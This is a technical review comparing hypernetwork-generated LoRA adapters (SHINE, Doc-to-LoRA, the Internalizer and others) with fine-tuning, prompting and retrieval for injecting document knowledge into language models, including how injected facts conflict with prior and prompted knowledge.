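Liu and colleagues compared how well SHINE models of different sizes could reproduce text 40% of the way through the first training stage. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty. A small version, with rank 4 for both the Meta LoRA and the generated adapter, had a perplexity of 1.88. Adding two layers to the generator's four lowered it to 1.79. Raising the Meta LoRA's rank to 128 brought it to 1.50, and also doubling the generated adapter's rank to 8 brought it to 1.32. The last change also doubles the number of memory tokens, so it enlarges both the adapter and the generator's intermediate representation of the text. Using a larger base model also lowered perplexity.

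Raising Doc-to-LoRA's rank from 8 to 16 also increased its score from 81% to 90% of the prompted model's on SQuAD and from 66% to 71% on DROP, but lowered it by one point on ROPES. Zhong and colleagues enlarged Doc-to-LoRA and found that a larger generator doesn't always help.

Dhankhar and colleagues carried out a more systematic study, with generators of 167 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They built a dataset, MegaWikiQA, from Wikidata5M, a database of about 22 million facts such as "the capital of Germany is Berlin". A program follows a random chain of one to four facts and turns it into a question by fixed rules. It might go from Marie Curie to her country of citizenship, then to that country's head of government, and then to his birthplace. The question names only Marie Curie and the three steps, and the answer is the birthplace. The program uses only relations with a single correct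 answer. The training set has 1.25 million questions in 36 subject areas.

Dhankhar and colleagues use four test sets of 10,000 questions each. One covers the same subjects as the training data ("in distribution"). The other three cover philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, which they kept out of training. Of these three, one has questions in the usual form, one has paraphrases by GPT-4.1, and one is multiple-choice.

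The loss is the same as in Generative Adapter's second stage. To describe how it falls with scale, Dhankhar and colleagues fitted a power law

loss = a · sᵇ

where s is the quantity they varied and b is the exponent. Doubling s multiplies the loss by 2ᵇ, so a more negative exponent means faster improvement.

| Quantity varied | In distribution | Held-out subjects | Held-out, paraphrased | Held-out, multiple choice |
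|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator width | −0.096 | −0.100 | −0.036 | −0.075 |
| Generator depth | −0.088 | −0.096 | −0.042 | −0.063 |
| Facts per example | −0.080 | −0.077 | −0.028 | −0.077 |
| Base model size, with generator | −0.226 | −0.184 | −0.107 | −0.171 |
| Base model size, with LoRA fine-tuning | −0.250 | −0.151 | −0.083 | −0.119 |
| Base model size, with full fine-tuning | −0.249 | −0.183 | −0.069 | −0.101 |

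Doubling the generator's width lowers the in-distribution loss by about 6%, and doubling the size of the base model lowers it by about 14%. A wider or deeper generator helps much less on paraphrased questions. All the fits are to loss rather than accuracy, and most use only five sizes.

For this design, adding layers is clearly a better use of compute than increasing width. Width and depth have similar exponents, and going from 1 layer to 16 lowers the fitted loss by a little over a fifth, as does going from a width of 64 to 1,024. But by the paper's estimates, the extra layers add less than 2% to the compute per example, while the extra width multiplies it by 7.4. This is because most of the generator's parameters are in its output heads, which grow with width and hardly at all with depth.

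Dhankhar and colleagues recommend enlarging the base model before the generator. Their results may overstate the benefit, because the generator grew along with the base model. It had 310 million parameters for the smallest base model and 2.8 billion for the largest, since a larger base model has more and wider matrices to produce weights for. The questions also favour base models that already store many facts. For a chain of four facts, the generator receives only one, and the base model has to supply the other three.

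### What the generator sees during the test

The comparison with fine-tuning depends on what information each method has when it answers, and the paper doesn't make this clear. Dhankhar and colleagues state that no method can access the corpus during evaluation, but they also describe adapters "conditioned on the injected facts at inference time", and their generator needs a set of facts as input to produce an adapter. The most plausible reading is that the generator receives a small set of facts for each test question, including one relevant fact, and outputs a new adapter each time. The restriction on corpus access would then mean only that it can't look up anything else.

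The fine-tuned models have no such input. No fact in the test questions appears in the training data, so fine-tuning can't have taught the models those facts. It can teach them the form of the questions and how to use what they already know. This would explain why extra adapter capacity barely helped. Raising the LoRA rank from 2 to 64 lowered the fitted in-distribution loss from 0.59 to 0.54, with almost all of the improvement by rank 16.

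It is therefore surprising that fine-tuning does better on familiar subjects, with lower loss and slightly steeper exponents. For a base model of 7 billion weights, the fitted curves give a loss of about 0.43 with the generator, 0.38 with LoRA fine-tuning and 0.32 with full fine-tuning. If the generator did receive a relevant fact for every question, it used those facts poorly, possibly because averaging all the facts it receives into a single vector loses too much information.

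On the held-out subjects, the generator's loss falls faster as the base model grows, most clearly for paraphrased and multiple-choice questions. Dhankhar and colleagues conclude that generators become the better choice at larger scales. But if only the generator receives relevant facts, its advantage may come from this extra information rather than from a better way of learning. The base model's accuracy on the held-out subjects was also already about 4.8% above its average for the other subjects, so they aren't especially unfamiliar. Repeating the test without the relevant fact in the generator's input would show how much of the advantage depends on that fact.

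The result for the number of facts is also hard to interpret. Loss fell as the sets grew from 2 facts to 52, even though only one fact in each set was relevant. Dhankhar and colleagues attribute the drop to the additional evidence. Another possible cause is that the generator processed far more text during training, using almost 14 times the compute per example.

### A base model with 284 billion weights

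In October 2026, Devine and colleagues presented the Internalizer, a generator for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. They report that no earlier generator of this kind had worked with a base model of more than 14 billion weights. Training a generator for such a large model takes a lot of compute because every step includes a forward and a backward pass through the model.

Devine and colleagues reduced the computation needed by training on small models first. At least 90% or so of the Internalizer's parameters are in a shared part that works with any base model, and thin input and output layers adapt it to each one. They trained the shared part on five models with 1 to 3 billion weights, raising the maximum document length from 64 to 4,096 tokens. They then attached new input and output layers for DeepSeek and continued training for about three days on 64 H200 graphics processors,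 or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours. In a smaller experiment with 64-token documents, generators that started from the pretrained shared part passed 90% accuracy at predicting the text, while one that started from scratch stayed below 75% after the same number of steps.

The training task is to reproduce the document word for word, as in SHINE's first stage. Common words are easy to predict and make up most of a text, so an ordinary loss devotes much of the training to them. Devine and colleagues add a second term:

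loss = L + λ · L_err

Here L is the usual next-token loss and L_err is the same loss computed only on the tokens the adapted model still gets wrong. In the last stages λ was 1.5, which gave these tokens 2.5 times the weight of the others. The tokens it gets wrong are often names and numbers, which are the details people ask about.

On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the base model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly with the adapter and 63.4% without it. This accuracy improved most on documents similar to the training data, by 25.9 percentage points, and least on novels, by 17.3. The correct token was among the model's five most likely predictions 97.8% of the time with the adapter and 83.5% without it.

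These figures measure *teacher-forced* accuracy: the model predicts each token from the true preceding text, even after a mistake. The base model can therefore get 63.4% of tokens right on documents it has never seen, and the adapter's contribution is the 21.5-point increase to 84.9%. During the test, the context window contains all the preceding text of the document as well as a three-word instruction, although Devine and colleagues write that it contains only the instruction.

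Someone who asks about the contract's delivery date doesn't supply the words that precede it in the document. The model has to connect the question with the right clause, and a wrong first token can spoil the rest of the answer. Even writing the document out unaided would be much harder than the test. If errors were independent, a model with 84.9% accuracy per token would get a 20-token sentence entirely right about 4% of the time. This estimate is rough because real errors cluster around difficult words. SHINE's perplexities come from the same kind of test, but Liu and colleagues also tested question answering. Devine and colleagues did not test it, and they describe the Internalizer as a basis for later fine-tuning on such tasks.

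Some of the 21.5 points may also come from the block that the Internalizer includes in every adapter, which is the same for all documents. This block could improve predictions by adjusting the model to the format. Testing the model with another document's adapter would separate this effect from the effect of the document itself.

Accuracy collapsed on documents longer than those in training. At 8,192 tokens the adapter was at most 3.1 points better than no adapter, and at 16,384 tokens accuracy fell to between 22 and 25%, far below the base model's. Doc-to-LoRA had seemed to handle longer texts better. Its generator trained on texts of at most eight chunks and still found a hidden number in texts of 40 chunks. Both methods add up the updates from separate chunks, but in that test all chunks except one contained only filler. When every chunk has content to store, the updates probably interfere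 with each other much more, so finding one hidden number is weak evidence that an adapter can hold a long contract.

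## What is gained and lost compared with fine-tuning?

Generating an adapter avoids the training run that fine-tuning needs for every document. In most published tests, generated adapters also score higher than fine-tuned ones, even though gradient descent can keep improving an adapter while a generator has to produce it in one pass. How much this means depends on how well the researchers fine-tuned the comparison adapters.

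### Doc-to-LoRA against distillation

Charakorn and colleagues score an answer by the words it shares with the reference answer, then divide by the score of the base model with the document in its prompt. An adapter that scores 1 therefore does as well as putting the document in the prompt. They compare Doc-to-LoRA with context distillation on questions that another model writes about the document. They also distil the prompted model's answer to the test question, which gives a rough upper limit. This has no practical use, because anyone who already has that answer doesn't need an adapter.

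| Test | Doc-to-LoRA | Distillation on generated questions | Distillation on the test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 100 samples | 0.866 in 0.09 s | 0.650 in 631 s (100 questions) | 0.988 in 8.8 s |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.857 in 0.21 s | 0.745 in 465 s (25 questions) | 0.901 in 40 s |
| MultiFieldQA | 0.481 in 0.20 s | 0.528 in 431 s (25 questions) | 1.041 in 42 s |
| QASPER | 0.534 in 0.18 s | 0.480 in 410 s (25 questions) | 0.945 in 41 s |

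On SQuAD, distillation's score rose from 0.506 with 20 questions to 0.601 with 50 and 0.650 with 100. Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge that with hundreds or thousands of questions it would probably beat Doc-to-LoRA, but would take much longer. They attribute the generator's lead to its training, which used only a few questions per text but covered millions of texts, so the questions were far more varied than any set someone would write for one document.

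The other three tests use documents of up to 32,000 tokens, although the longest text in the generator's training data had 2,344. Many of these documents exceed the base model's context window, so the prompted model used as the reference received shortened versions. Doc-to-LoRA beat distillation on two of the three tests, but its scores on MultiFieldQA and QASPER were about half the prompted model's.

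Doc-to-LoRA's high score on 2WikiMultihopQA is probably due largely to what the base model already knew. Liu and colleagues ran another model, Qwen3-8B, on the same three tests without any document, and it reached 59% of its prompted score on 2WikiMultihopQA, 33% on QASPER and 24% on MultiFieldQA. Doc-to-LoRA's scores follow the same order. Its results also vary with the base model. With Mistral 7B, neither Doc-to-LoRA nor distillation did much better on long documents than the model without the document, and Charakorn and colleagues don't explain why.

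Doc-to-LoRA saves memory as well as time. For short passages, it needed less than 2 GB of additional memory to produce an adapter, while distillation on generated questions needed more than 40 GB. For long documents, distillation used 39 to 79 GB, while Doc-to-LoRA used 12 to 31 GB, or less than 5 GB when it generated the adapter one layer at a time.

The test with a number hidden in filler used a separate generator, which Charakorn and colleagues trained in about three hours on one graphics processor. Its 640,000 training texts had at most 256 tokens each, yet recall of the number stayed nearly perfect in texts of up to about 40,000 tokens. But every training example asked for the same kind of number, in the same words as the test. The generator could learn to store that number and ignore everything else, which wouldn't work when people may ask about any part of a document.

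### SHINE and Generative Adapter

Liu and colleagues tested SHINE on 15-question conversations about texts from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with matching web passages. For the fine-tuning comparison, they trained a separate rank-8 adapter for each text on five other conversations about it.

| Method | F1 | Preparation | Answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without the text | 23.2 | none | 11.0 s |
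| Fine-tuned adapter | 33.0 | 29.3 s | 11.0 s |
| SHINE | 55.6 | 0.3 s | 11.0 s |
| Text in the prompt | 69.4 | none | 14.2 s |

SHINE recovered 70% of the gain from putting the text in the prompt, while fine-tuning recovered 21%. SHINE came close to the prompted model on the first question but fell behind as the conversation continued. Liu and colleagues think this happened because the conversation grew longer and SHINE had not been trained on long inputs. If they are right, asking each question in a new conversation should restore most of the lost accuracy.

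They also compared SHINE with Generative Adapter. The SQuAD variants with a stated length surround the relevant passage with others.

| Test (F1) | Without the text | Generative Adapter | SHINE | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 22.0 | 70.3 | 63.6 | 86.8 |
| SQuAD, about 500 tokens | 22.0 | 48.8 | 53.4 | 85.9 |
| SQuAD, about 1,000 tokens | 22.0 | 43.0 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| SQuAD, about 2,000 tokens | 22.0 | 39.9 | 37.5 | 84.9 |
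| HotpotQA | 26.9 | 40.8 | 59.0 | 68.7 |
| MuSiQue | 11.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 27.8 | 32.9 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

Generative Adapter leads on plain SQuAD and on its longest variant. SHINE leads clearly on the last three tests, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The two may have run on different base models, since each generator works only with its own base model and Charakorn and colleagues tested the published Generative Adapter on Mistral 7B. In that test, Generative Adapter had a higher F1 than Doc-to-LoRA (63.2 against 51.5) because its answers were short, even though its recall was lower (64.3 against 83.5). Short answers are less likely to explain its lead over SHINE, because SHINE also learned from short reference answers.

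The additional passages matter more than the ranking. They lowered the prompted model's F1 by 2 points and both generators' F1 by between 26 and 30, although the answer was still in the text. SHINE had already lost 19 points at 1,000 tokens, which is within the length it was designed for.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, SHINE scored higher than the model with the text in its prompt. But Liu and colleagues had trained SHINE on other questions from the same dataset, so it had learned the kind of answer the test requires. The prompted model had no such training, so the higher score doesn't show that an adapter can hold more than the text.

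SHINE-R, the version for long documents, did worse. Liu and colleagues trained it on texts of up to 18,000 tokens. On five question-answering tests with long documents, it recovered 16 to 34% of the difference between the model without the document and the model with it. On a sixth test, summarizing meetings, it recovered 85%, perhaps because a summary needs fewer exact details. Liu and colleagues suspect it had too little training.

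### How well tuned was the fine-tuning?

An appendix to the SHINE paper reports what happened when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for longer and on more conversations. F1 on MS MARCO rose steeply:

| Training conversations per text | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.6 (14 s) | 27.8 (28 s) | 35.1 (56 s) |
| 5 | 25.8 (23 s) | 32.7 (47 s) | 52.0 (94 s) |
| 10 | 32.8 (47 s) | 50.6 (94 s) | 58.5 (187 s) |

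The comparison in the main text fine-tunes on five conversations for ten epochs (passes over the training data). Doubling the epochs would have raised fine-tuning's F1 from about 33 to 52. With ten conversations and 20 epochs, fine-tuning reached 58.5, above SHINE's 55.6. Its scores were still rising, so 58.5 is probably not the limit.

Fine-tuning also had an advantage in this test. The same procedure produced both the training and test conversations, so some test questions may closely resemble training questions. The times seem to cover only the training, not writing the conversations. Even by these figures, SHINE was about 600 times faster than the quickest fine-tuning run that scored higher.

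Doc-to-LoRA's comparison has a similar weakness. Distillation with 20 questions scored 0.506 on the 100 SQuAD samples but 0.689 in another of the paper's tables, which is higher than the 0.650 reported for 100 questions. Doc-to-LoRA did better on the 100 samples than in the other table, so they don't appear to be unusually hard. The training settings probably differed. A hundred questions should also cover nearly every fact in a paragraph, so missing facts are unlikely to explain the low score. Too little training, or answers in a form that the scoring penalises, seems more likely.

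The training data can make as much difference as the length of training. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted adapters to the introductions of 15 recent research papers and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers from 0 to 10. With Llama 3.1 8B, adapters trained on the original text scored 3.2, those trained on 40 questions and answers scored 5.9, and those trained on a mixture of the original text, questions, summaries and rewritten versions scored 6.8. Questions written by GPT-4.1 also worked better than questions written by Llama itself. Any generator will therefore look better against fine-tuning if the fine-tuned adapters were trained only on raw text.

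The generators thus outperform fine-tuning only when preparation time is short. With one or two minutes per text, fine-tuning came close to SHINE, and with three it did better. No one seems to have independently replicated either comparison with fine-tuning yet. The closest attempt is by Zhong and colleagues, who retrained Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE and found that both performed far worse than the prompted model.

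### Test-time training

Liu and colleagues also compare SHINE with test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from the texts it encounters in use. SEAL, for example, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write its own training data. PaST adds skills acquired through reinforcement learning to what the model learns from the texts. Liu and colleagues compare SHINE's score of 63.6 on SQuAD with scores for these methods from the PaST paper.

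| Method | One passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model without the text | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| Training on the passage | 33.5 | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Training on the passage and GPT-4.1's material | 46.3 | 59.4 | 49.2 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 58.2 | 46.4 |
| PaST, one round | 50.8 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| PaST, two rounds | 56.9 | 58.7 | 49.2 |

The main text uses the column for 200 passages, where a single updated model has to answer questions about all 200. SHINE instead generates a new adapter for each passage and answers with only that one attached, so the column for one passage is a closer match. Using that column would have favored SHINE, because nearly all the methods did best with 200 passages. Liu and colleagues evidently chose the strongest results for the competing methods.

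Other differences make the size of SHINE's lead uncertain. The test-time methods ran on Qwen2.5-7B and SHINE on Qwen3-8B. Without the text, the models scored 32.7 and 22.0, which suggests that the scoring differed as well as the models' knowledge. SHINE had also trained on SQuAD's training questions. These differences could easily account for SHINE's lead of 4 points over the best result for 200 passages, or 7 over the best for one. Its speed advantage is much more certain, since SHINE needs no training on the new passage.

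### How much can an adapter hold?

If a rank-8 adapter were too small for a document, no generator could fix that. Back and colleagues measured the capacity of adapters fitted by gradient descent, using a phone book of invented names and numbers and a list of false statements such as "Paris is in Italy", which a model can't already know. They varied the rank from 2 to 1,024 and the amount of material from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

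Higher ranks stored more. At any fixed rank, accuracy fell once the material passed a certain amount, and it fell earlier at low ranks. Back and colleagues also computed how efficiently an adapter uses its parameters:

efficiency = T_max / N_params

T_max is the largest number of tokens of material for which accuracy stays above a chosen threshold, and N_params is the number of weights in the adapter. Efficiency peaked at low ranks and then declined. Doubling the rank therefore lets an adapter hold more, but beyond the peak it holds less than twice as much.

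For a fixed number of weights, several small adapters can hold more information than a single large one. A 64,000-token phone book overloaded a single adapter, and accuracy also suffered when the whole book was in the prompt. Several small adapters, each holding one part of the book, kept high accuracy as long as the software always selected the right one. In the test on research papers, the software had to pick an adapter by comparing the question with the stored texts, and it chose wrongly so often that one adapter for everything could do better.

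Using several adapters at once avoids the choice, but the adapters interfere with each other. When Back and colleagues concatenated three adapters, which adds up their updates, performance collapsed because the combined change was too large. They recovered most of the lost performance by dividing every B and A by √N, where N is the number of adapters. This divides each product BA by N, so the updates are averaged instead of summed. Doc-to-LoRA also concatenates adapters, but its generator is trained on texts split into several chunks and so learns updates that work together. *Latent Merger* (2026) proposes combining documents earlier, in the generator's intermediate representation, and decoding the result into one adapter of limited rank.

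Back and colleagues found that answers got steadily worse as the number of merged adapters grew from one to five, even with a gentler merging method and only relevant adapters. This may partly explain why generated adapters do badly on long documents, but it is an inference from adapters trained by gradient descent.

For short passages, adapter size is less likely to be the main obstacle. SHINE's adapters have rank 8, and so did the fine-tuned adapter that beat them. Doc-to-LoRA's SQuAD score rose when its rank doubled, but doubling the rank also doubles the number of vectors its generator uses to summarise the passage, so the improvement could come from either change.

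Fine-tuned adapters, like generated ones, are much less accurate on long texts than a model with the full text in its prompt. In another experiment, Back and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-8B on long stories and articles. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about such texts, accuracy was 26.1% without the text, 44.1% with one adapter per text and 72.9% with the full text in the prompt. Retrieval, which puts only the excerpts that best match the question in the prompt, reached 64.5%.

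### What an adapter costs

With a training cost T for the generator, n documents and a generation time g, each document costs

T / n + g

and fine-tuning costs f per document. The generator becomes cheaper once n exceeds T / (f − g). For Doc-to-LoRA, T is five days on eight processors, or 3.46 million processor-seconds, and g is 0.086 seconds. Distillation with 100 questions takes 631 seconds, so the two methods cost the same at about 5,500 documents. With 1,000 documents, each one's share of the training would be nearly an hour. With 100,000 it would be 35 seconds.

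If 20 questions were enough, distillation would take 129 seconds and the break-even point would rise to about 27,000 documents. A generator that takes more compute to train also raises the break-even point. Zhong and colleagues spent around 13,000 processor-hours retraining Doc-to-LoRA for a base model of 4 billion weights, enough to distill about 74,000 documents at 631 seconds each (although distillation would also take longer with the larger model). These figures exclude the work of producing the generator's training data. For someone who downloads a finished generator, T is close to zero, so the generator saves time from the first document.

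Generating an adapter soon takes less total computation and time than rereading the text for every question. By Liu and colleagues' formulas, Qwen3-8B needs about 17 trillion arithmetic operations to read a text of 1,150 tokens, and SHINE needs about 26 trillion to read it and generate the adapter, so the adapter saves computation from the second question. By the times that Zhong and colleagues measured for a text of 2,048 tokens, SHINE and Doc-to-LoRA save time from the second question and CLIK from the third.

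But a server doesn't have to reread the text, because it can keep the key-value cache from the first question and reuse it for later ones. The adapter then saves only the attention to the stored tokens, which is about 5% of the work per token for a text of 1,150 tokens. This saving makes up for SHINE's additional 9 trillion operations after about 14,000 tokens of questions and answers, or 200 questions of 70 tokens each, including the answers. The saving in memory is larger, since the cache takes up about 170 MB and the adapter 44 MB. By the same formulas, the cache is smaller than the adapter for texts of fewer than 296 tokens.

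These break-even points leave out the generator's training. If each question saves 182 milliseconds because the model doesn't have to reread the document, it would take roughly 260 million questions to make up for 13,000 processor-hours of training. Longer documents would lower that number, but generated adapters also lose the most accuracy on them. Saving computation is therefore a poor reason to train a generator when the document could go in the prompt instead. Better reasons are shorter delays, lower memory use and more room in the context window.

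### When to use which

If the text fits in the prompt and a wrong answer would have serious consequences, putting the text in the prompt is the best choice. This had the highest accuracy in most of these tests, needs no preparation and leaves the wording available for checking. For texts that are too long, retrieval is the first thing to try, because it did much better than a trained adapter on QuALITY.

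Fine-tuning suits a small number of documents that stay the same for months and receive many questions. Minutes or even hours of training per document then hardly matter, and the developer can keep adding training questions until the adapter is good enough. A generator suits thousands of short texts that change often, when time or memory is limited and a generator has already been trained for the right base model. One example is a phone assistant that has to absorb each day's messages, if its user can tolerate some wrong answers.

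Developers can also combine the methods. Charakorn and colleagues suggest starting distillation from a generated adapter, which could save much of the training time, but they haven't tested this. They tested the adapter together with the shortened text in the prompt, and on two of the three long-document tests this worked slightly better than the shortened text alone. Devine and colleagues propose the same combination as an "accuracy mode" for the Internalizer but haven't yet reported question-answering results. In Back and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-8B, adding three merged adapters to the full text raised accuracy on QuALITY from 72.9% to 76.3%, while adding a single adapter for the whole text lowered it to 67.5%, so an adapter can evidently interfere with the model's use of text in its prompt.

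## What happens when injected knowledge meets other knowledge?

Most tests so far used one document's adapter and asked about facts that the base model probably didn't know. In practice, a document may correct something the model learned in training, the prompt may contain other text, and an operator may want to inject several documents at once. Generated adapters do much worse in all these situations, and can also change answers unrelated to the document.

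### When the document contradicts the base model

Suppose a document states that the capital of France has moved to Lyon. With the adapter that Doc-to-LoRA generates from it, the model still answers "Paris". Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, explain such failures by comparing two quantities. For every possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit, and in these tests it outputs the token with the highest one. Let ℓ₀ be the logits of the base model alone and ℓ₁ the logits with the adapter. The base model's preference for the old answer is

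prior margin = ℓ₀(Paris) − ℓ₀(Lyon)

and the adapter's push towards the new one is

adapter margin = [ℓ₁(Lyon) − ℓ₀(Lyon)] − [ℓ₁(Paris) − ℓ₀(Paris)]

The model answers "Lyon" instead of "Paris" only if the adapter margin is larger than the prior margin. If the prior margin for "Paris" is 6, and the adapter raises "Lyon" by 3 and lowers "Paris" by 1, the adapter margin is 4 and the model still answers "Paris".

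Cheng and colleagues attribute the weak push to the generator's training. The training documents rarely contradict the base model, so a push strong enough for new facts already gives a low loss. The generator therefore never learns to push harder when the base model strongly predicts a contradictory answer.

To test this, they wrote KID-Bench, a set of 489 questions. 245 concern invented people and companies, 50 are meant to combine a new fact with a known one, and 194 concern documents that contradict the model's existing knowledge. The contradictions are light (the 2028 Olympics take place in Berlin), medium (the speed of light is 250,000 km/s) or deep (the French capital is Lyon). An answer counts as correct if it includes the document's version anywhere. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma 2.

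| Method | New facts | Light conflicts | Medium conflicts | Deep conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 96.7 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, moderate boost | 95.5 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 60.9 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, conflict-aware boost | 97.1 | 78.1 | 83.6 | 71.0 |
| Document in the prompt | 97.6 | 71.9 | 65.6 | 63.8 |

With 60 to 70 questions per level, the differences between the levels in the first row could be chance. The effect was much clearer when Cheng and colleagues used a finer measure, sorting the conflicts by the probability that the base model assigns to the old answer. Doc-to-LoRA's accuracy fell from 68% in the lowest quarter to 16% in the highest. With Mistral 7B, accuracy was between 55% and 59% in three groups and 19% in the group with the strongest priors, but that group had only 16 questions.

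Cheng and colleagues also measured both margins for each of the 194 conflicts and found that the inequality predicted the outcome every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the adapter margin minus the prior margin is ℓ₁(Lyon) − ℓ₁(Paris), so the inequality only restates that "Lyon" has the higher logit once the adapter is attached. The measurements also contradict the paper's initial claim that the adapter margin is roughly constant, since its standard deviation was 1.6 times its mean. They now claim only that the adapter margin doesn't depend on the prior margin.

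### Strengthening the adapter

The best evidence for their account comes from changing the adapter's strength. For each layer, they multiply the size (norm) of A by that of B. They then select the quarter of the layers with the largest products and multiply A by 1.75 in those layers, which requires no training. As this factor increased, accuracy on deep conflicts rose almost steadily, from 46.4% without a boost to 76.8% at a factor of 3, while accuracy on new facts stayed above 96%. The choice of layers also matters. On 30 deep conflicts, boosting the strongest layers gave 43% accuracy, boosting random layers gave 31%, and boosting the weakest layers gave 23%, the same as no boost.

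Adapters for Qwen3-4B were only about a quarter as strong as those for Gemma 2, and the model gave the document's answer in 35.6% of all conflicts. Scaling the adapters up by a factor of 3 raised this to 74.7%, so in many of the failures the adapter already contained the new fact but was too weak to change the answer.

The conflict-aware version first asks the base model the question without the adapter. If the reply contains a phrase such as "I don't know", the adapter runs unchanged. Otherwise the software doubles A in the strongest third of the layers. This check hardly separates conflicts from new facts. A variant based on the probability of the reply's first token boosted 193 of the 194 conflicts but also 98 of 100 questions about new facts, with about the same accuracy. The improvement over the moderate boost therefore seems to come from the stronger setting. Even with that setting,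 the model gave the document's answer to only 47% of the questions in the quarter with the strongest priors.

The prompt is clearly a safer place for corrections than the adapter. On medium and deep conflicts, the boosted adapter does better than the document alone in the prompt, but adding an instruction to trust the document raised the prompted model's accuracy on these two levels to 99.2%, against 76.9% for the boosted adapter. Mistral 7B reached 98.3% on 60 conflicts without such an instruction.

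Cheng and colleagues also fitted adapters to single conflicting documents by gradient descent, and these overrode 70 to 85% of deep conflicts, depending on the base model, so the adapter format isn't the main obstacle. They suggest training generators on documents that contradict the base model, which would address the cause directly, but they haven't tried it.

### When the prompt disagrees with the adapter

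Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a third source of knowledge in *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*. They took questions that Qwen3-8B answers correctly and had another model write two false statements for each. They put one in the prompt and used SHINE to turn the other into an adapter, so the base model, the prompt and the adapter each supported a different answer. In 3,268 such cases, the model gave the prompt's answer 57.1% of the time, the adapter's 27.2% and its original answer 8.8%. The remaining 7% of answers matched none of the three.

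The adapted model kept the original answer mainly when the base model had given it a very high probability. The base model's probability for the first token of the original answer averaged 0.96 in these cases, compared with 0.84 when the adapted model gave the prompt's answer and 0.89 when it gave the adapter's. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' findings for a different generator.

Zheng and colleagues swapped the two statements and repeated the test, in case the model had followed the prompt only because the prompt's false statement was more plausible. Among the cases where the model had followed the prompt, it did so again in 71% after the swap. In 22% it stayed with the original statement, which was now in the adapter. They conclude that the choice depends more on a statement's location than on its content.

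The result is less clear for cases where the model had followed the adapter before the swap. After the swap, it followed the adapter again in 46% of them and stayed with the same statement, now in the prompt, in 40%. But 46% is well above the adapter's overall share of 30% after the swap, so on some questions the model seems to favour the adapter whichever statement it carries.

### Steering the model towards one source

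Zheng and colleagues then looked for the difference inside the model. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, they recorded the activation vector h in a run without any false statement and the change d that the adapter causes. They split d into two parts:

d∥ = (d·h / ‖h‖²) h, and d⊥ = d − d∥

The first part, d∥, only changes the length of h, while the second, d⊥, points in a new direction. Adding d⊥ to the clean activations made the adapter's answer much more probable, especially in the middle and late layers, while adding d∥ had little effect. This difference is partly expected, because the layers of such models normalise the length of their input, which cancels much of any change in length.

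More usefully, one direction works for many facts. Zheng and colleagues averaged d⊥ over 1,000 questions for the adapter, and did the same for a false statement in the prompt, which gave one steering vector per source and layer. For each source, they chose the layer where its vector worked best on that source's answers, then added multiples of the vector, from −3 to 3, in 100 new three-way conflicts. A larger multiple of the adapter's vector shifted probability from the prompt's answer to the adapter's, and the prompt's vector did the opposite. They plot average probabilities but don't state how often the final answer changed.

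### Combining facts from different sources

A model can fail to combine facts from different sources even when the sources don't conflict. Suppose the adapter contains the invented fact that Marn Velick was born in Norway, and someone asks for the capital of the country where he was born. To answer, the model must combine that fact with one the base model already contains, that Norway's capital is Oslo. Zheng and colleagues built 2,400 two-step questions. In 800 of them, the base model already contains the first fact, and in another 800 it contains the second. In the remaining 800, both facts are invented, so one comes from the prompt and the other from the adapter.

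A model can get such a question right without connecting the facts if the prompt mentions only one capital, because it can just name that one. A second version therefore has two parallel chains, for example with another person who was born in Peru, and a separate question about each. The last column of the table averages the two.

| Source of first fact | Source of second fact | Correct, one chain | Correct, two chains |
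|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Prompt | Base model | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Base model | Adapter | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4% | 1.7% |

The model connects its own knowledge with text in the prompt fairly well, but hardly ever with facts in an adapter. The 96.4% in the last row came almost entirely from the shortcut. The model seemed to do moderately well on three-step questions that drew on all three sources, getting 22 to 68% correct depending on the order. But with two chains, it chose the endpoints of both at similar rates, whichever chain the question was about.

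Usually the model stopped after the first step. With the first fact in the adapter and the second in the base model, it answered "Norway" instead of "Oslo" in 97% of cases. With two chains, it named the two countries about equally often, so it had also mixed up which person was born where. This suggests that part of the problem is how precisely SHINE stores facts. Some wrong answers to the three-step questions were slight misspellings of the right invented name, which also suggests this. Asking the model for each fact in the adapter separately, with both chains present, would show how many failures occur before it has to combine facts.

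Cheng and colleagues' results for Doc-to-LoRA seem to contradict this, since the three base models they tested answered 68 to 78% of the combination questions correctly. But their sample question asks which currency Finland uses, after a document about a Finnish company, and a model can answer that without the document. If other questions in the set are similar, the scores are weak evidence that the models can combine facts.

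### When several documents go in together

Concatenation raises the adapter's rank with every document, so an operator who keeps adding documents needs a way to combine them into an adapter of fixed size. *Latent Merger* shows why simple arithmetic on generated adapters fails. It compares adapters for different SQuAD passages by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was below 0.03 for fine-tuned adapters, 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.89 for SHINE, so most of a SHINE adapter is the same for every passage.

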